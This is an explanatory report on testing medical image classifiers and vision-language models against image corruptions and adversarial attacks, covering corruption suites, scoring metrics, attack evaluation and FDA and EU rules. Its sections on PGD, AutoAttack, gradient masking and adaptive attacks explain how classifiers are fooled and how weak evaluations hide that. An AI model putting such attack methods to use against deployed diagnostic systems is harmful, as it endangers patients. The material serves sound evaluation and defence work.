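Most of the teams described so far made their own altered images, so a five-point loss in one paper may come from a much stronger blur than a five-point loss in another. A corruption suite is a published set of altered images that everyone can test on. Its makers apply degradations such as blur, noise and compression, at several strengths, to an existing test set. The usual template is ImageNet-C, a 2019 suite of everyday photographs with five strengths, or severities, of each corruption. SAM-C covers only moles, but other suites cover many organs, and some researchers use them to test models that answer in words.

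### Different corruptions for skin, retina and chest

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) built *MedMNIST-C*, a suite of corrupted test sets, from 12 public datasets covering nine types of imaging. They chose the corruptions for each dataset separately, based on earlier studies of what goes wrong when clinics take and process such images. Four of the datasets are relevant to the three tasks. DermaMNIST and ChestMNIST contain shrunken images from HAM10000 and ChestX-ray14, and PneumoniaMNIST is the paediatric pneumonia set. RetinaMNIST has 1,600 retinal photographs in the five grades of retinopathy.

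| | Skin | Retina | Chest (both sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | JPEG compression, pixelation | JPEG compression, pixelation | JPEG compression, pixelation |
| Noise | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Gaussian, speckle | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot |
| Blur | Defocus, motion, zoom | Defocus, motion | Gaussian |
| Brightness and contrast | Each raised and lowered | Each lowered | Each raised and lowered |
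| Specific to the task | Black corners, printed characters | None | Gamma correction, up and down |
| Total | 15 | 8 | 13 |

Dermoscopes can leave the corners of a picture black, and cameras sometimes print text over it. X-rays are particularly prone to noise, and hospitals often apply gamma correction, which changes the mid-tones more than the darkest and brightest areas. The quality of a retinal photograph depends on lighting, so the suite includes darker, lower-contrast versions.

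The lists omit several changes that caused trouble in earlier experiments. The skin list doesn't include rotation or surgical ink, and the chest list doesn't include changes to drains or left-right markers. A classifier that relies on chest drains could therefore score well on the whole suite.

Applying 15 corruptions at five severities to DermaMNIST's 2,005 test images produces 150,375 corrupted images. These show the same lesions as the originals, so they make the effect of each corruption clearer but add no evidence about new patients.

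### Scores relative to an old network

Plain accuracy is a poor basis for a score here. A classifier that always gives the most common answer is 67% accurate on DermaMNIST, according to *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers* (2026), and no corruption would change that figure. Di Salvo and colleagues use the balanced error, $E$, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy and so counts every class equally. With seven classes, the same classifier would have a balanced error of 86%.

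They then compare each network $f$ with AlexNet, the eight-layer network from 2012. For a corruption $c$ at severities $s = 1$ to 5, the two scores are

$$\text{BE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \text{rBE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s} \big(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\big)}{\sum_{s} \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

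BE divides a network's error on corrupted images by AlexNet's, and rBE divides the error that corruption added to the network by the error it added to AlexNet. Suppose motion blur raises a network's average error from 20% to 35% and AlexNet's from 25% to 50%. BE is 35/50, or 70%, and rBE is 15/25, or 60%. Lower is better for both. The researchers average each score over the corruptions, and the table gives the averages over all 12 datasets.

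| Network | Clean balanced accuracy | Corrupted | Points lost | BE | rBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 | 131.5 | 166.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 | 114.8 | 148.4 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 | 93.0 | 114.0 |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 | 76.3 | 59.9 |

The vision transformer is the most robust by every measure, but the other networks' scores are harder to interpret. Di Salvo and colleagues call VGG16's drop severe because its rBE is above 100, yet VGG16 lost fewer points than AlexNet. DenseNet-121 lost more points than ResNet-50 but has the better rBE.

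These contradictions can arise because rBE averages ratios. Suppose AlexNet loses 1 point under one corruption and 30 under another, while a second network loses 3 and 20. The second network loses fewer points in total (23 versus 31), but its losses are 300% and 67% of AlexNet's, so its average rBE is 183%. Corruptions that barely affect AlexNet can therefore dominate the score, so rBE is safer to read alongside the points lost.

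A suite also stops being a fair test once developers train on its corruptions. Di Salvo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without altered training images and measured AUROC on the corrupted test images. RandAugment, the generic method in the table, applies random changes not designed for medicine.

| AUROC on corrupted images, in % | Skin | Retina | Paediatric pneumonia | ChestX-ray14 |
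|---|---|---|---|---|
| No altered training images | 78.1 | 70.8 | 84.7 | 66.2 |
| Gain from RandAugment | 4.1 | 3.2 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| Gain from the suite's corruptions, leaving out the category tested | 6.8 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Gain from all the suite's corruptions | 16.3 | 8.5 | 12.6 | 10.1 |

Training on all the suite's corruptions gained an average of 9.2 points across the 12 datasets. When the category of corruption being tested was left out of training, the gain was 4.0 points, almost the same as RandAugment's 3.9. Most of the advantage therefore came from training on the corruptions used in the test.

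Test sets usually apply one corruption at a time, although a hurried photograph can be dark, tilted and blurred at once. *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations* (Chuah, Yan and colleagues, 2024) combined noise, contrast changes, blur, rotation and tilt on PneumoniaMNIST. Networks trained with perturbed images did better on the combinations than networks trained on clean ones, and did not do significantly worse on clean images.

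### Shrunken images and 1,080 retinas

The original MedMNIST images are 28 by 28 pixels, so one pixel of a DermaMNIST image covers about 344 pixels of the HAM10000 photograph. MedMNIST-C uses a later release at 224 by 224, the usual input size for classifiers, where one pixel covers about five. Researchers still use the small version, however. *Promise and Limits*, for example, tests networks for 28-pixel images on MedMNIST-C's corruptions, so its results are not comparable with Di Salvo's.

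Even at 224 pixels, the suite shrinks images before blurring them, so the network's input is blurrier than a photograph from a shaky camera would be after shrinking.

The retinal set is also tiny, with 1,080 training images and 400 test images. *A Shared-Backbone Approach for Multi-Task MedMNIST Classification* (2026) trained networks on 11 MedMNIST datasets at 28 pixels, and RetinaMNIST scored lowest in every run, with an F1 score between 0.35 and 0.44. The paper attributes this to the small number of training images and the loss of fine retinal detail. When a network grades clean photographs this poorly, corrupting them can lower its score only a little further.

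The small test set also makes balanced accuracy unstable. If the rarest grade had 20 test images, one changed answer would move that grade's score by 5 points and the balanced accuracy by 1 point. The Kaggle/EyePACS test set is over 100 times larger.

### Small classifiers trained on few images

In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) tested four networks, each with fewer than a million parameters and trained from random weights on 50 images per class. Their own design, ZACH-ViT, is a vision transformer that ignores the position of each part of the image. They used their own five corruptions (noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes, compression and blanked-out squares) instead of MedMNIST-C's lists, and also ran FGSM and PGD attacks. The table gives F1 averaged over the seven diagnoses for skin, and AUC, apparently calculated from yes-or-no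 answers, for pneumonia. The PGD columns average the results over four attack budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

| Network | Skin, clean | Skin, corrupted | Skin, PGD | Pneumonia, clean | Pneumonia, corrupted | Pneumonia, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 0.202 | 0.188 | 0.073 | 0.804 | 0.753 | 0.309 |
| Minimal-ViT | 0.211 | 0.188 | 0.043 | 0.681 | 0.681 | 0.141 |
| TransMIL | 0.298 | 0.259 | 0.070 | 0.808 | 0.774 | 0.242 |
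| ZACH-ViT | 0.301 | 0.272 | 0.074 | 0.813 | 0.775 | 0.231 |

ZACH-ViT has the highest scores on corrupted images, but its lead over TransMIL is much smaller than the variation between training runs. All four networks perform poorly on skin images. An F1 of 0.30 is better than the roughly 0.11 that always answering "ordinary mole" would give, but it is far from useful.

Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero report the share of clean performance that each network retained, but warn that a network can retain more simply because it started lower. Minimal-ViT scored no lower on corrupted pneumonia images than on clean ones, yet it still had the lowest score of any network on the corrupted images. No network withstood the adversarial attacks, and the pneumonia scores under PGD were below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

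In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured probabilistic robustness on bowel-tissue images from PathMNIST, another MedMNIST dataset. ResNet-18 dropped from 90.68% accuracy on clean images to 40.20% robustness under motion blur. They also reported a robustness of 62.84% when they brightened the images and 76.83% when they darkened them, so even the direction of a change can matter.

Those figures don't apply to moles, retinas or X-rays, because telling the nine tissue classes apart depends on different details. They do show that an average over a whole suite depends on which corruptions it includes. ResNet-18 performed far better under changes of colour saturation than under motion blur, so a suite with more saturation changes and less motion blur would give the same network a much better score. MedMNIST-C also gives the strongest blur the same weight as the mildest, although mild blur is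 probably far more common in clinics.

### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and replies in text. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five such models and two segmentation models, which outline structures in an image. Their suite covers eight types of imaging and has 40 types of perturbation. Twelve are general, such as blur and rotation, and 28 imitate faults of particular machines, such as streaks caused by metal in CT scans.

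Each severity level corresponds to a range of the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. For each perturbation, a program searches for the strength that gives an SSIM of 0.90 to 0.98 at level 1, falling to 0.50 to 0.59 at level 5. This makes the levels more comparable between blur and noise, but SSIM doesn't measure whether signs of disease are preserved. Erasing a few microaneurysms could change the diagnosis while hardly changing the SSIM.

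In the question-answering test, the models answered 500 questions zero-shot, meaning without training on the task. According to the abstract, accuracy dropped by under 20% for the medical models and by 54% for Gemini-2.5-flash. These are relative losses, although the paper defines its robustness measure in absolute terms. Gemini was the most accurate model on clean images, at 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points on altered ones, falling to about 31%. GPT-4o-mini lost about 6 points, falling from 50.0% to about 44%, and MedGemma, a medical model from Google, lost 3.1 points.

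The size of Gemini's loss is hard to reconcile with the results for single perturbations, where the most damaging, motion blur and Gaussian blur, each lowered accuracy by around 8 points. Even if the two remaining models had lost nothing, the average loss over the five models would be about 9 points, and the worst perturbation can't lower accuracy by less than the average one. Perhaps the figures for single perturbations exclude Gemini. Accuracy also counts declining to answer as an error, so Gemini would be marked wrong for replying that a blurred image was unreadable, though in a clinic that might be the right reply.

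MedGemma's small loss is ambiguous too, because a model can often answer without using the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), removing the images from illustrated *New England Journal of Medicine* cases lowered GPT-5's score by only about 13 points, from 80.89% to 67.56%. A corruption test of such a model needs a run without images for comparison.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found a related problem with everyday pictures, in which mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy, partly through unstable changes from wrong to right answers.

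A model's score can also stay flat under corruption because the model gives nearly every image the same answer. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, criticised MedMNIST-C for its low resolution and built another suite, MediMeta-C, with seven corruptions. They used it to test models that choose whichever written diagnosis best matches the image. Of its 624 chest X-rays of children, 234 (37.50%) are normal, and three of the four models they had not trained further scored exactly 37.50% on clean images. One of them, BioMedCLIP, also scored 37.50% under four of the seven corruptions and never more than 39.81%, so it almost certainly labelled nearly every X-ray normal.

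On the 640 retinal photographs, BioMedCLIP scored 20.94% both on clean images and under five corruptions, while two other models stayed close to 79.06%. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if BioMedCLIP always answered "normal" and the other two always answered "abnormal", or the reverse. Constant answers are a simpler explanation for the stability on retinal images than anatomical context, the explanation Imam and colleagues give.

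They also fine-tuned BioMedCLIP on a tenth of the clean training images. On MedMNIST-C's version of the children's X-rays, the fine-tuned model was 87.02% accurate on clean images and 79.26% under motion blur, but only 37.79% under impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. That last score is again about what a model would get by calling every child healthy, so this model probably does detect pneumonia in clean images but misses nearly all of it under impulse noise.

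These models could also reject poor images before anyone relies on them. Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026), in *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, asked 16 models to rate images from MediMeta-C from 1 to 5. Pixelation lowered the average rating by 20.6%, but brightness changes by only 0.8%. The wording of the request mattered almost as much as pixelation. Telling the models that a clean image came from an old device lowered the rating by 14.7%, and naming a world-class institution raised it by 17.2%. A clinic with old cameras could therefore have more of its good photographs rejected.

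Results for particular products age quickly. By August 2026, *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) had tested newer models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, and changed the wording of the questions as well as the images.

### The three tasks inside larger suites

The broad test suites no longer focus on skin, retina and chest images. These supply four of MedMNIST-C's 12 datasets, so two thirds of its overall average comes from other datasets. MedFM-Robust gives no separate result for chest X-rays and does not split its 500 questions by organ. Its skin results are for outlining lesions, and its retinal results are for outlining the optic disc and the cup at its centre, which doctors measure to look for glaucoma. The next table gives the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one (1 is perfect) and the absolute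 drop in overlap under general and machine-specific perturbations. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters.

| Model and training | Skin, clean | Loss, general | Loss, specific | Optic disc, clean | Loss, general | Loss, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, all parameters | 0.953 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.952 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
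| MedSAM, LoRA | 0.926 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.919 | 0.048 | 0.084 |
| SAM-Med2D, all parameters | 0.944 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.950 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| SAM-Med2D, LoRA | 0.921 | 0.106 | 0.045 | 0.844 | 0.063 | 0.109 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that LoRA is the least robust form of training, with nearly twice the average performance loss of full fine-tuning. That holds for the optic disc, but on skin the LoRA version of MedSAM lost slightly less than the fully fine-tuned one. These figures don't measure whether a model can still diagnose melanoma or retinopathy. Blur can hide the pigment pattern inside a mole while leaving its outline easy to find.

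The three tasks are still useful for studying a failure in depth. Researchers can follow up a poor result with repeated photographs of the same mole, retinal images from another country or X-rays with labelled drains, which a blurred copy of a test set cannot replace. The tasks also remain a common choice for small test suites. In *CRS-Bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared 15 pretrained networks on ISIC 2019, APTOS 2019 and CheXpert, with MIMIC-CXR supplying X-rays from a second hospital. They kept each network fixed, trained a simple classifier on its output, and applied five corruptions at three severities.

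Their robustness score for skin and retina is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\bar{\delta} + \delta_{\max}}{2}, \qquad \delta_j = \max\left(0,\ \frac{A_0 - A_j}{A_0}\right)$$

where $A_0$ is the clean AUROC, $A_j$ is the AUROC under corruption $j$, and $\bar{\delta}$ and $\delta_{\max}$ are the average and worst relative drops. For chest X-rays, they average in the drop at the second hospital as a third term. Including the worst drop prevents a network from hiding one bad failure behind many mild ones. But guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, not 0, so the score favours networks that start low. A network that falls from 0.96 to chance has a relative drop of 48%, and one that falls from 0.73 to chance has a drop of only 32%, though both have become useless.

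One of the five corruptions is Rician noise, which is typical of MRI scans, but none of the datasets contains MRI scans. MedMNIST-C's lists of corruptions fit these images better.

On clean retinal photographs, RETFound had an AUROC of 0.907, about the same as a vision transformer pretrained on everyday pictures (0.906). MedGemma did best, at 0.958. Medical pretraining seemed to matter more when chest classifiers were tested on X-rays from the second hospital, where the medically pretrained networks averaged 0.717 and the general ones 0.540. However, two of the medical networks, BioViL and CheXzero, were pretrained on MIMIC-CXR, which contains X-rays from that hospital.

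Corruption can also make a network's confidence less reliable while leaving its ranking of patients, as measured by AUROC, mostly intact. On corrupted skin images, MedGemma still separated the diagnoses well, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew by 11 percentage points. A clinic that refers uncertain cases to a doctor would then refer the wrong ones more often.

Lin and colleagues also found that MedGemma's written answers were less accurate on all three datasets than a simple classifier trained on its internal image features. When one prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning about retinal photographs, their software could extract a grade from only 64.6% of the replies. A low score for a model that answers in words can therefore reflect how it writes its answers as well as how accurately it interprets the image.

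## How to read a performance figure measured under perturbation

Suppose a paper reports that a melanoma classifier is 80% accurate under attack. The figure could describe a classifier that withstands the attack or one that calls every mole benign. A reader can usually find out which by asking these questions in order:

1. What was the score on unaltered images, and does it beat always giving the commoner answer?
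2. Which measure did the researchers use, and did they fix the threshold before the test?
3. What change did they allow, and on which pixel scale?
4. What did the attacker know, and how good was the attack?
5. How many diseased images did the test set contain, and did the researchers keep each patient's images together?
6. Was the tested model a product or a replica?

### The clean score, the measure and the threshold

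Readers need the score on unaltered images, or clean score, to tell how much of a poor result the perturbation caused. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide for people who develop defences, lists a missing clean score among the flaws that can invalidate a claim of robustness. Defences are changes meant to make a classifier resist attacks, but they can also make it less accurate on ordinary images.

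The clean score also has to beat a program that ignores the image. If 8% of the test images show disease, a program that always answers "healthy" gets these scores:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0% and 100% |
| F1 for the disease | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 |

This is how the chest classifier of 2018 kept an accuracy of 92.1% while its AUROC fell almost to chance. Where a measure has a chance level, it helps to divide the loss by the clean score's lead over chance:

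$$\text{share of lead lost} = \frac{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{perturbed}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{chance}}}$$

A 0.10 drop in AUROC removes a quarter of a classifier's margin over chance (0.50) if the AUROC starts at 0.90, and half if it starts at 0.70.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on whether the researchers chose the threshold before or after perturbing the images. Suppose the raw scores of healthy and diseased patients follow two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold gives 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Poor lighting then lowers every score by half a standard deviation. At the old threshold, sensitivity falls to 78% and specificity rises to 96%. Researchers who choose a new threshold on the dark images get 90% for both again and report no loss. AUROC is about 0.965 both before and after the scores shift. A clinic sets its threshold before its patients arrive,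 so its sensitivity in poor lighting would be 78%.

### Converting a budget to grey levels

The grey levels in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255. If a program rescales brightness to run from $a$ to $b$, a budget of $\epsilon$ allows each pixel value to change by

$$\Delta = \frac{255\,\epsilon}{b-a}$$

grey levels.

| Stated budget | Grey levels if brightness runs from 0 to 1 | Grey levels if it runs from −1 to 1 |
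|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 2.55 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 4 |

Some programs instead subtract the average brightness and divide by the standard deviation, which is about 0.225 for ImageNet pictures on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.02 is then only about 1.1 grey levels. Saving the file may also erase changes of less than half a level.

Finlayson and colleagues did not state the scale of their 0.02 perturbation, so it may be the same size as the 0.02 that Bortsova and colleagues used, or twice as large. A factor of two matters because when Bortsova's team doubled the PGD budget from 0.01 to 0.02, the average AUROC of the attacked retina classifiers fell from 0.72 to 0.56, and at 0.04 it was 0.37.

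Perturbations with the same budget can be more visible on one type of image than on another. Bortsova's team noticed perturbations on chest X-rays that were almost invisible on retinal photographs at the same budget. The team recommend choosing a budget for each type of image and explaining how visibility was judged, ideally by showing the images to medical experts who don't know which ones are altered.

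### What the attacker knew

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues insist on one because a robustness claim is otherwise impossible to refute, since a developer could dismiss any successful attack as a kind the classifier was never meant to resist. Bortsova and colleagues knew of no earlier robustness study in medical imaging that had stated its threat model explicitly.

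The two teams seem to disagree about secrecy. Carlini's team assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works. They accept a secret only if the owner can easily replace it and outsiders can't discover it by querying the system. A new random number for each image can meet both conditions. An architecture or a private training set isn't easy to replace, because the developer would have to build a new classifier after a leak. Bortsova's team, however, advise developers to withhold such details in addition to using other defences.

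Both positions make sense because the teams want to measure different things. A test with full access to the classifier is meant to find the worst case, while a black-box test with a surrogate estimates what an outsider could do today. A good black-box score is therefore no evidence that the classifier would withstand an attack if the model leaked. A bad score may exaggerate the danger if the surrogate was trained on the same images as the classifier.

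### Why a failed attack does not prove robustness

An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. One common reason is gradient masking, where the network's gradients don't help the attacker even though the network is still easy to fool.

A two-class network shows how this happens. If $z_y$ and $z_{\text{other}}$ are its raw scores for the correct and the wrong class, and $p_y$ is its probability for the correct one, the gradient of the usual loss is

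$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x\,(z_y - z_{\text{other}})$$

Suppose the scores are 2.3 apart, so $p_y$ is about 0.91. Multiplying both scores by ten leaves every diagnosis the same, but the scores are now 23 apart and $1-p_y$ is about one ten-billionth. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds $p_y$ to 1 and the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the researcher records a failed attack even though the network is as fragile as before.

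Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in published defences. One network was 81.3% accurate on clean everyday photographs and still 79.7% accurate under a gradient attack with the usual loss. When they attacked it with a different loss, accuracy fell to 41.2%. Their loss is

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

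where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest raw scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves this ratio unchanged.

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a version of DLR. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as fooling the classifier if any of the four succeeds. In tests on 49 published models, it gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. Croce and Hein call it a minimal test, not the strongest possible one.

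AutoAttack doesn't work unchanged on most classifiers in this field. Its DLR loss needs at least three classes, and the version in the package needs at least four, but many melanoma, retinopathy and pneumothorax classifiers have only two. A tester could instead use the difference between the two raw scores, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does.

Accuracy under several attacks also has to be counted image by image, because different attacks can fool a classifier on different images. Suppose one attack fools it on images 1 to 5 out of ten and another on images 4 to 8. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but the classifier gets only images 9 and 10 right under both, so its accuracy under attack is at most 20%.

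Carlini and colleagues give a long checklist for spotting weak attacks. These checks are among the easiest to apply to a published white-box result:

| What should happen | Likely problem if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Many small steps fool more images than one large step | Poor settings or masked gradients |
| A larger budget fools more images | An error in the attack |
| A very large budget brings accuracy down to guessing | An error in the attack or masked gradients |
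| Attacks with gradients beat attacks without them | Masked gradients |
| Doubling the number of steps makes no difference | The attack stopped too early |

The first check does not apply to black-box attacks. In Bortsova's retina test, the one-step attack lowered AUROC to 0.44, while PGD lowered it only to 0.56, perhaps because PGD fits its perturbation too closely to the surrogate model.

Testing with several similar attacks is not much better than testing with one. Carlini's team consider BIM and PGD nearly identical apart from the random starting point, so the four attacks that Ma and colleagues ran in 2019, which included both, were less varied than they look.

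A defence can pass every check and still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with that defence in mind. Zhou's attack on the detectors of altered medical images was adaptive. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), researchers read the papers and source code of 13 published defences, looked for likely weaknesses and developed attacks to exploit them.

Later work tries to make such evaluations less dependent on the tester's skill. The test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) changes the classification problem so that adversarial examples certainly exist, then checks whether the attack finds them. If it doesn't, the attack is too weak for its failures to show that a model is robust. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) has a program choose the combination of attacks,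 which Croce and Hein had chosen by hand. The paper uses RobustBench, a public leaderboard that then listed AutoAttack scores for more than 120 defended models.

A mathematical proof of robustness would avoid the problem of weak attacks, and such proofs are possible for some networks when the perturbation budget is small. But Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof typically covers only a specific set of images, so it does not guarantee robustness on the next patient's photograph.

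### Test-set size, repeated patients and replicas

A sensitivity of 90% is only an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of diseased images. If a classifier finds a share $\hat p$ of $n$ diseased images, the 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

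For a test set of 300 images, it gives:

| Result | Images that count | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% accuracy | 300 | 86% to 93% |
| 90% sensitivity, half the images diseased | 150 | 84% to 94% |
| 90% sensitivity, a tenth of the images diseased | 30 | 74% to 97% |

In the last row, when a perturbation lowers measured sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the classifier misses three more diseased images. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 3 percentage points, researchers need about 385 diseased images, or 3,850 images in all if a tenth show disease.

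The intervals assume that every image comes from a different patient. If the 300 images are three near-identical X-rays from each of 100 patients, they contain little more information than 100 images, and the interval for 90% accuracy widens to about 83% to 94%. No interval corrects for a score inflated by patients who are in both the training and test sets. The intervals also don't cover variation from retraining, which changed some of Rodriguez and colleagues' results by ten points or more.

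Most of the published attacks were on replicas, so a reader should compare the replica's score on unperturbed images with the original system's. The original figure is worth looking up, because one version of Finlayson's paper gives the AUROC of Gulshan's retinopathy system as 0.936 instead of 0.99, which makes the replica's 0.910 look close. The replica ranked about 9% of pairs of diseased and healthy images in the wrong order, compared with about 1% for the original, though the two were tested on different photographs.

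### A screening example

Changes in sensitivity and specificity are easier to judge as numbers of people. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of 10,000 people with diabetes have referable retinopathy, and that blur lowers a classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 75% and its specificity from 95% to 90%.

| | Sharp photographs | Blurred photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased people flagged | 900 | 750 |
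| Missed cases | 100 | 250 |
| False alarms | 450 | 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 66.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 88.5% |

On blurred photographs, the classifier's accuracy falls by only 6 points, but it misses two and a half times as many cases and raises twice as many false alarms. It is also less accurate than a program that labels everyone healthy, which would score 90%.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the medical name for precision. With $\pi$ for the prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, it is

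$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi\,\text{sens}}{\pi\,\text{sens} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{spec})}$$

If only 1% of the people had referable disease, the same classifier would have a PPV of 15.4% on sharp photographs and 7.0% on blurred ones. A PPV from a test set where half the images are diseased therefore doesn't apply to a screening clinic.

The table's second column gives the results when every photograph is blurred. If a random fifth are blurred, the programme misses 130 cases and raises 540 false alarms. But in the EyeQ retinal dataset, the most advanced cases were the most likely to have unusable photographs. If two fifths of the people with the disease had blurred photographs, the programme would miss 160 cases.

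### Why a successful attack gives no clinical error rate

An attack that fools the classifier on every image doesn't mean that the classifier will be wrong about every patient. If someone attacks a share $q$ of the images, the overall error rate is

$$e = (1-q)\,e_{\text{clean}} + q\,e_{\text{attack}}$$

The experiment measures the error rate on attacked images, $e_{\text{attack}}$, but not the fraction of images that are attacked, $q$. If the clean error rate is 10% and one image in 10,000 is attacked, an attack that always works raises the overall error rate to 10.009%.

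The value of $q$ depends on the people who use the classifier. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that developers ask whether users have a reason to manipulate the output and whether they could alter the input unnoticed.

The same equation shows when a defence is worth using. In the skin experiments of Rodriguez and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 6 points and raised accuracy under attack by about 73 points. At those figures, the defence reduces total errors only if $6(1-q) < 73q$, which means that $q$, the share of images attacked, must exceed about 7.6%. The threshold is lower if an error under attack does more harm than an ordinary one.

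Testing random changes, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, comes closer to measuring an error rate if a clinic's images vary as the experimenter assumed, but it can miss rare failures. If 300 random changes cause no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A worst-case attack can find such a failure but can't measure how often it would happen.

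### What regulators ask for

The main American document on this kind of evidence is still a draft, published by the FDA in January 2025. Its 67 pages of recommendations for devices with AI software cover a product's whole life, including the application to sell it and its maintenance afterwards (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA expects developers to describe the model's architecture, test it on representative populations, address bias and monitor the product in use for changes in performance over time (drift).

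On 1 October 2026 the FDA made finishing this guidance one of its top priorities for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Even the final version will contain only nonbinding recommendations.

FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer describe in advance how it will modify the AI in a device. A robustness score applies only to the version tested, so the manufacturer would need to repeat the test after such a change.

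For generative AI, which includes models that answer in words, the FDA has so far published only an August 2026 discussion paper, which proposes benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no current requirements.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Manufacturers will have to state the accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Systems will have to cope as far as possible with errors and faults in their surroundings. The article also names adversarial examples among the attacks that manufacturers must guard against where appropriate.

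Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists medical devices among the products with the 2028 date. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, considers it settled that the high-risk rules apply in addition to the existing law on medical devices, which some manufacturers had hoped would be enough. The high-risk rules cover AI devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale.

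Article 15 requires protection against "unauthorised third parties", which may not describe a dermatologist who is entitled to submit photographs to an insurer's classifier but alters them first. The article also sets no minimum accuracy under attack and no perturbation budget, so manufacturers will have to choose their own tests and justify them.
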